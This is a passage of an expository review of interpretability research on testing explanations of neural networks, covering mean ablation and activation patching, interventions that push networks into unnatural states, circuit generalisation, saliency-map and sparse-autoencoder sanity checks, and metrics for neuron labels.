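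But freezing nodes at their means can also make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose a node outside the circuit pushes the answer towards a single mark on some programs and towards a double mark on others, and its average push is zero. Mean ablation removes this interference, whereas resampling keeps it but applies it to different programs. Gao and colleagues worry that mean ablation may remove variation the model depends on, and as a partial safeguard they check that removing the circuit destroys performance. That check shows that the circuit matters without ruling out that other nodes matter too.

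They have a better argument against swapping activations only between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs but not within them, so a swap within a pair leaves the name unchanged. The test therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to where the model needs it. Mean ablation finds that part. In their early experiments, good scores were easier to get with paired swaps, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

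### States that the network never reaches

Causal scrubbing gives each component only values that it takes on actual inputs, but it can combine those values in ways that no single input would. Other interventions move the network further from its normal states. As with causal scrubbing, most of them leave it unclear whether the result describes how the network normally works or only how it reacts to unusual conditions.

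Researchers first studied this problem in tests that delete parts of the input. An image classifier may fail on an image partly covered by grey squares because the squares hide something important, or because it never saw such images in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that attribution methods ranked as most important from both the training and test images, then trained a new classifier on the altered training images. Since the new classifier had seen such images in training, their unfamiliarity could not explain a drop in accuracy. Many popular attribution methods were no better than choosing pixels at random.

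Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new classifier is trained without the removed pixels and may learn to rely on others that the original classifier didn't use. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their ears, and an attribution correctly highlights the ears. A new classifier trained on images with the ears removed may do just as well using tails, and the correct attribution will then score badly. The experiment measures how much information about the label only the removed pixels held, not what the original classifier used.

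Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed a different remedy in 2021, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argued that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They therefore train the model from the start on some inputs with words removed, then use that same model for both the explanation and the test. This doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model that already exists.

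A wrong explanation can look perfect when an intervention puts the network in a state that no input would produce. For example, a network could have three neurons that take the values (x, 0, x) on input x, and an output equal to twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no connection to the output and the second is 0 on every input, so only the third contributes to the output.

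On input 1, the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. A researcher suspects that the network stores x in the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, and patches in that direction's value from input 5. The patch raises the sum of the first two neurons from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network gives for input 5.

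The swap has exactly the intended effect on the output without changing the neuron that normally determines it. It succeeds because it sets the second neuron to 2, a value that no input produces. Patching either of the first two neurons alone leaves the output at 1.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and reported examples in real language models, including on IOI. It matters most for methods that search for a direction that can be swapped successfully, such as the distributed interchange interventions described earlier, because the search can find a direction like this one.

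Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of those methods, argued in a 2024 reply that under the definition Makelov and colleagues use, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. If they are right, the definition is a poor way to reject explanations automatically. But the three-neuron case still shows that a successful swap is evidence of control over the output, and that more evidence is needed to show that the network normally produces its output the same way.

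In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often push activations away from those that occur naturally. They call such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. Both occur in the three-neuron example. Moving the first neuron from 1 to 3 is harmless because nothing else in the network uses its value, while moving the second from 0 to 2 causes the whole effect.

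The distance an activation has moved is therefore a poor guide to whether the test is misleading. Grant and colleagues train their interventions with a penalty that keeps the resulting activations closer to natural ones, which makes pernicious shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out. A shift that is harmless for one output may also affect another that the researcher didn't measure.

### Faithful to a stated family of interventions

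If the verdict depends so much on the intervention, one solution is to make the intervention part of the claim. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this in their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that for every intervention in the family

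|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change in the output's logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution predicts beforehand. The second, validity, is that training prepared the model for the states these interventions produce.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built the language model Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. Its training replaces random tokens with a mask token and teaches the model to restore them, so masking a word during a test produces a kind of input the model saw in training. Just before the output, a module expresses each logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. Changing one concept therefore changes the logit by exactly the change in that concept's contribution.

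This definition is better than just claiming that an explanation is faithful, because it specifies which experiments could refute the explanation. But it leaves several things untested, even in Steerling.

Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in the logit when they mask that token, so the scores automatically pass the agreement test for single-token masks. They can fail when several tokens are masked together. In the earlier example with the words A, B, C and D, every word scored 0 because deleting it alone changed nothing, yet deleting A and C together removes the answer. The scores are therefore faithful for single masks but unfaithful for pairs, even though training covered both kinds of input.

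A test may also fail to answer the intended question even when the replacement is familiar to the model. A model trained to fill in masks predicts the missing word from the surrounding words. Masking "Dallas" therefore shows what the model does when the city's name is hidden, which isn't direct evidence of what it would do with "Oakland" or with no city at all.

Madsen and colleagues count an edit to a concept as valid if it stays within the range of values observed for that concept. In the three-neuron network, this rule would have allowed the misleading swap, because the patched direction had exactly its normal value for input 5. The rule applies only to the patched direction, so it wouldn't exclude the second neuron's value of 2, which occurs on no input. The problem is smaller in Steerling, where the logits are a plain sum of the concepts' contributions and no inactive pathway comes after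 the concepts. But the exact sum describes only the last step, not how the earlier layers determined which concepts were present.

Agreement doesn't test whether the concepts are named accurately either, which Madsen and colleagues list as a separate requirement. In their example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. A reader could use the numbers to predict correctly what happens when someone changes the concept, but would misunderstand what changed.

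Few existing language models could meet the validity condition for tests of circuits, because ordinary training never fixes an attention head at its mean or gives it a value from another prompt. A strict reading of the condition would rule out most of the evidence about circuits, including results that have correctly predicted a model's behaviour. It seems better to require that every explanation be reported with the interventions used to test it, and to require validity only for claims about normal operation. An engineer who plans to delete a component from a deployed model, for example, needs to know how the model will behave without it, even though that state never occurred in training.

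## Does the explanation hold on inputs it was not found on?

An explanation can also fail when the intervention stays the same and the inputs change. Suppose researchers find a circuit using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They could then use the same ablation to test the circuit on four kinds of new input.

| New inputs | Example | What a failure would suggest |
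|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples of the same kind | The same sentence with other names | The circuit fits only the prompts that produced it |
| A new prompt format | "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John" | The circuit depends on the wording |
| A new domain | A gift in a novel or a court report | The circuit depends on the type of text |
| Inputs searched for to break the circuit | The worst of a million prompts | A good average hides bad failures |

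Held-out examples are the easiest to obtain, but they share every quirk of the originals.

### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single neurons represent in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

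On questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active when someone asked about the meaning of a song. On passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event. In online novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had used only the Quora questions would probably have labelled the neuron "song meanings", and testing the label on more Quora questions would probably have confirmed it.

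Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four text collections. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, which we would not expect to represent a concept.

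Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and share a subject. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each collection are about different subjects. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns.

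The neurons carried some meaning that held across collections. The researchers checked whether each common word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within any one collection, but of only 1.9% in all four.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary translation model to show why the choice of label can matter. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. The labels "doctor" and "male" fit this neuron equally well on every training sentence and on any held-out sentence of the same kind. If the right label is "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it is "male", the neuron only expresses a gender the sentence already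 gives. Only a sentence about a female doctor, or a man with another job, can show which label is right.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often explain a network by simplifying it. They might compress its activations to a few dimensions, plot them, and infer an algorithm from the plot. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a simplified model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

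They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model had to predict which type of bracket should close next. Its first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

The researchers then compressed the numbers that determine where the second layer attends. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from training, even when the bracket types differed. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The compression had kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new arrangements.

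Another simplification, which made the second layer attend only to the position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. So an explanation can pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another, and it can make a model look less capable or more reliable than it is.

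Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for tasks that require precise copying, such as repeating a variable's name. For one head, simplification reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in another language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

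The researchers studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might close some of the gaps. Others may remain, because a feature that matters on unfamiliar inputs may account for very little of the variation in the activations, and compression discards such features first.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

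Circuits can change with the wording of a prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fall cleanly into two groups, depending on the order of the two names. For paraphrased prompts about subject-verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports two groups of circuits with almost no overlap between them.

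It is hard to predict which changes to the input will matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sentences with either name order fell into the same group, while passive sentences formed another. On a different task, replacing commas with full stops made no difference.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task to test whether different circuits for different groups of inputs mean that the model uses a different mechanism for each group. Each prompt contains a sequence of five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to repeat the sixth word. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare, so the researchers drew them from four frequency bands, based on the training text, and used a mixture of all four as a fifth condition. They ran ACDC, the method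 that removes connections one at a time, three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

The circuits differed by frequency. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable and appeared in all five models.

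The researchers then tested whether the connections found only for one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those unique to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the original band, so connections that looked specialised for rare words also helped with common words.

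Much of the variation seems to come from the search itself. When several connections can do the same job, a slight change in the inputs can change which ones ACDC keeps. Even within one band, only 21 to 27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits did about equally well on each other's test prompts.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word meant that the model should copy an answer from the prompt, and another meant that it should recall a memorised pairing. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

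This is good evidence that different circuit diagrams don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. But the study varied only word frequency, not the form of the prompt. The circuits for paraphrased prompts differ much more, with almost no overlap, so separate mechanisms are more plausible there, though someone would still have to test whether the circuits work on each other's prompts.

A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a circuit will work equally well on all inputs. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. When the researchers repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits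 transferred better in four of the five models.

### Circuits that recur for the wrong reason

A circuit may hold on many inputs because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore measures how consistent a circuit is across examples of one task separately from how specific it is to that task. The study covers six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models.

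For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit S consists of the components selected for at least half of the examples. If Cᵢ is the set selected for example i, consistency is

Reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where the vertical bars denote the number of components in a set. To measure specificity, the researchers removed circuits and tested the model on 200 held-out examples. The specificity gap is how far accuracy on a task falls when they remove its own circuit, minus the average fall when they remove another task's circuit.

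They did this for large components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and for single neurons, estimating effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components are consistent, but with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. A circuit like this would probably pass a test on new examples or a new format, but we would learn little from that about how the model adds numbers or chooses names. Addition was a partial exception, because removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated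 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that seemed to matter for a typical example. This could be because the model handles each example differently, because many neurons are interchangeable (as the connections in the copying task were), or because the estimates are noisy. The study doesn't separate these possibilities. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

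The estimation method also made a large difference. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of large components had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

### The worst inputs

Most of these results are averages, and an average can hide a complete failure. Suppose an explanation predicts a model's answer correctly on 9,900 of 10,000 inputs, and the 100 failures are all the inputs of one rare type. Its overall agreement is

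0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%

but its agreement on the rare type is 0%. If that type later makes up 30% of the inputs, overall agreement will fall to 70%. A small test might not reveal the problem at all, because 100 random inputs have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of the rare type. The IOI circuits that matched GPT-2 small on almost every sentence but reproduced few of its mistakes are a milder case of this.

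In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. One was the IOI circuit. Another completes Python documentation, and the third completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For each circuit, they ran a million tests and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities p and the circuit's probabilities q for the next token:

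KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

The sum covers every possible token, and the result is 0 if the two agree exactly. These were the results when the ablated parts took their values from the same kind of paired prompt as in the original tests:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

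If a model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 0.015%.

The inputs behind the worst scores look ordinary. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at a store, and Rachel gives a basketball to someone. GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Brandon", but the circuit confidently predicts "Rachel". The circuit for predicting years was much more reliable. Even on its ten worst inputs, its top predictions were all permissible years.

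Inputs where an explanation does badly can also show researchers where to look for its missing parts. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed replacement values from prompts with other places and objects, the IOI circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. They suspected that components outside the circuit became active for romantic objects. Zhang and colleagues, studying GPT-2 small's mistakes, later confirmed that the object influences which name the model chooses.

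The worst case in a million is a harsh standard, and it depends on how many inputs someone tries. A high percentile is more stable. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper limit on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A similar calculation gives 31,236 samples for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. These limits apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. The IOI prompts used just eight objects, so testing a million of them would not show whether the explanation holds for other objects.

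### How wide should the claim be?

No set of tests covers every input, but an explanation doesn't have to hold everywhere to be sound. "On Quora questions, neuron 221 is most active when someone asks what a song means" could be a good claim. It would be wrong to shorten it to "neuron 221 represents song meanings", which drops the limit to Quora questions. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) evaluates IOI circuits only on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right. That is reasonable for a claim about how the model succeeds, but it doesn't support a claim about the model's mistakes.

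Researchers can avoid refutation by narrowing a claim after testing it. If they test a circuit on ten prompt formats, see it fail on four, and then say it applies to the other six, they have only described their results. The range is more informative if they state it before testing, in terms that let someone decide whether a new input falls inside it. For example, they could specify "prompts in which two people are named and one gives something to the other" rather than "prompts on which the circuit works", which no one can identify without testing the circuit on them.

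An explanation can also imply that it holds on a wider range of inputs than it was tested on. In defence of their harsher tests, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that nothing in the proposed IOI algorithm depends on the place or the object. If changing the object changes how well the circuit agrees with the model, that counts against the algorithm as a full account, even if the original researchers never tested that object.

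Lee and colleagues take a stricter view and argue that a useful interpretation should hold outside the distribution on which researchers found it. They cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Their requirement seems too strong for some purposes. A developer who wants to study refusals only in ordinary chats could still use the feature if it passes tests on new chats. But if the developer wants to use it to detect attempts to get around the model's refusals, users will have a reason to look for wording that the feature misses. A good average on ordinary chats is then weak evidence, and the developer should test the feature on inputs written to defeat it.

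## Would the test reject an explanation known to be wrong?

Suppose the refusal feature passes all of the developer's tests, including those on inputs written to defeat it. How reassuring this is depends on how often a useless feature would also pass. If the tests pass 95% of good explanations and 90% of bad ones, a pass raises the chance that an explanation is good from 50% to only 51%. If they pass just 5% of bad ones, the same score raises it to 95%.

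Researchers can check whether a test rejects wrong explanations by using a negative control, a case where a sound test must give a low score. They might give the test a wrong explanation of a real network, such as a label that belongs to another neuron. They might run their whole method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether it still produces a convincing explanation. Or they might build a network whose workings they already know and compare the true explanation with false ones. This also lets them check that the true explanation scores well, since a test that rejects every explanation is useless too.

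### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

Saliency maps are heat maps over the pixels of an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map of the same image at each stage. By the end, the classifier had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed a great deal.

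In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same for a network trained on these as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it isn't about the link between scans and diagnoses.

The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

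Whether two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, passed the test depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, which copies the shape of the image into the map, so a map of a bird still looked like a bird after several layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Sundararajan and Taly argued in 2018 that integrated gradients should count as passing because the sign is part of the method's output. That seems reasonable, though many published maps show only the size of each score, and readers would still see a bird in those.

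### Is the randomisation test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation failed partly because of the images. Each MNIST image is one handwritten digit on an empty background. A random network responds to the digit because the image contains nothing else, and a trained network uses it because the digit determines the correct label. The saliency maps for the two networks can therefore look alike even when both are correct.

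They therefore designed tasks in which training should change which part of an image a network relies on. In one task, many images contained both a digit and a shape, and one network learned to identify the shape while another learned to identify the digit. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and both photographs for a random network.

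This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. But for an ordinary photograph with one central object, the method's maps are still uninformative, because the user would see nearly the same map whatever the network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass on the new tasks.

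In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but much better than the plain gradient on another test. In that second test, they blurred the highlighted parts of an image and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. They give two reasons why the randomisation test might be misleading.

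One is that it rewards noise. The usual score for the similarity of two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, σ_AB is 0 and the similarity is close to 0, which is nearly the best possible result. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, so some of their success on this test may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

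The other reason is that a network with some random layers still computes part of what it did before. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a classifier, its output scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay similar too, but the test would treat that similarity as a failure. This objection is weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even then.

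Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank methods that pass. The argument about noise makes this hard to dispute. Later work also supports some caution about the test's results. In the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights, but Binder and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that a method's result can change with the model and the task. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) turns a fail into a pass with a small change, which makes the possible labels compete for each pixel and sets some pixels to zero. The paper claims only that this "possibly" improves the maps.

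### Readable features in random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers marked tokens in other passages and had a language model use the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature.

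For the largest model, the scores for trained and random copies overlapped. They fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each word's representation with new noise every time the word occurred. The gap between trained and random copies was wider in the smaller models.

The labels for the random copies could be correct. A random network treats every occurrence of "serendipitous" in much the same way, so one of its features may respond to that word, and a label describing it that way would be accurate. But it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned a concept. Heap and colleagues found a sign of the difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. The range of tokens widened in later layers of trained models, as it should if the features become more abstract, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.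 The researchers claim only that the average label score doesn't reveal anything extra that autoencoders may learn from trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they forced every feature direction to stay close to its random starting direction throughout training. Labels for these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, such as making Gemma-2-2B place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there, the constrained autoencoder scored 0.73 and the ordinary one scored 0.72.

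This control is less random than it sounds, because the directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That leaves room for a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. The part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active could also learn freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in another design the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So these scores do fall when the features are wrong enough.

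One standard test failed to reject even random features. It picks the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. In one comparison, the chosen feature was right 70% of the time whether the autoencoder's features were fully trained or had fixed random directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among about 74,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

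### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have the same weakness, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, an explanation is a simple model fitted to limited data, so it needs a margin of uncertainty and has to do better than stated alternatives.

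The simplest alternative is that the result comes from random computation. To test this, a researcher applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights. If T is the score on the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none of them reaches T, and about 0.04 if three do.

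The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. In every layer of BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer was distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

Another experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings, the model's representations of words before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random layers was far too large to be due to chance.

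Comparing BERT with random networks changed the conclusion because the words of a review already carry its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, but showing that BERT learned to compute sentiment in a particular layer requires a difference from random networks, which this experiment did not detect. A larger experiment might detect one, since the gap widened in later layers.

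*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar and gives a small example of incomplete explanations that would pass it. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Either would beat a random network, but neither is the whole mechanism. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 distinguishes the two circuits. The network then outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0.

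The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. That is sensible, but readers may not notice which kind of work they are reading unless the researchers tell them.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Random networks do not help test a label that is roughly right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, therefore introduce a known error into a correct label and check whether its score falls.

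Suppose a set of 10,000 images includes 100 images of cats, and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that also fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that also activate the neuron. Accuracy is the share of all images on which the label and the neuron agree. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

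| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| A label covering half the cats | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Unicorn | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.99 | 0 |

Recall is the same for "cat" and "animal", and precision is the same for "cat" and a label that misses half the cats. Accuracy is 0.99 even for "unicorn", because the neuron is inactive on nearly every image and the label doesn't apply to those images either.

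In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues remove a correct label from about half of the inputs it applies to, chosen at random. In the extra-labels test, they add the label to random inputs until it covers about twice as many as it should. They count a metric as detecting the change on a neuron if its score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric must detect both changes on more than 90% of neurons, including real neurons from image and language models and simulated ones that match their labels perfectly.

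Of the 18 metrics they tried, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. These are some of the results on real neurons:

| Metric | Detected missing labels | Detected extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, on top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
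| Correlation, on all examples | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Most failures came from neurons that are rarely active. In the cat example, losing half the cats lowers accuracy by 0.005, which is enough to count. With only 10 cats among the 10,000 images, losing half of them would lower accuracy by 0.0005, which is too little to count. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because most of their features are rarely active.

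The failure of recall also affects a common way to check a label, which is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. The label "picture" would get a perfect score for the cat neuron. Researchers named the "Texas" features mainly by reading passages on which each was active, and that step alone would not reveal that a name is too broad.

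Adding random images to a label is an artificial error, since people are more likely to choose a label that is too broad, such as "animal", than one that covers a hundred unrelated images. But Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used real broader categories. They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes even though it also depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

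### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

An early attempt to label neurons automatically ran into these problems. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

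Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing words that fitted each label, and searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the words that activated a neuron fitted its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did no better in these tests.

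The paper explains the discrepancy with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about one of the two years it covers. But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

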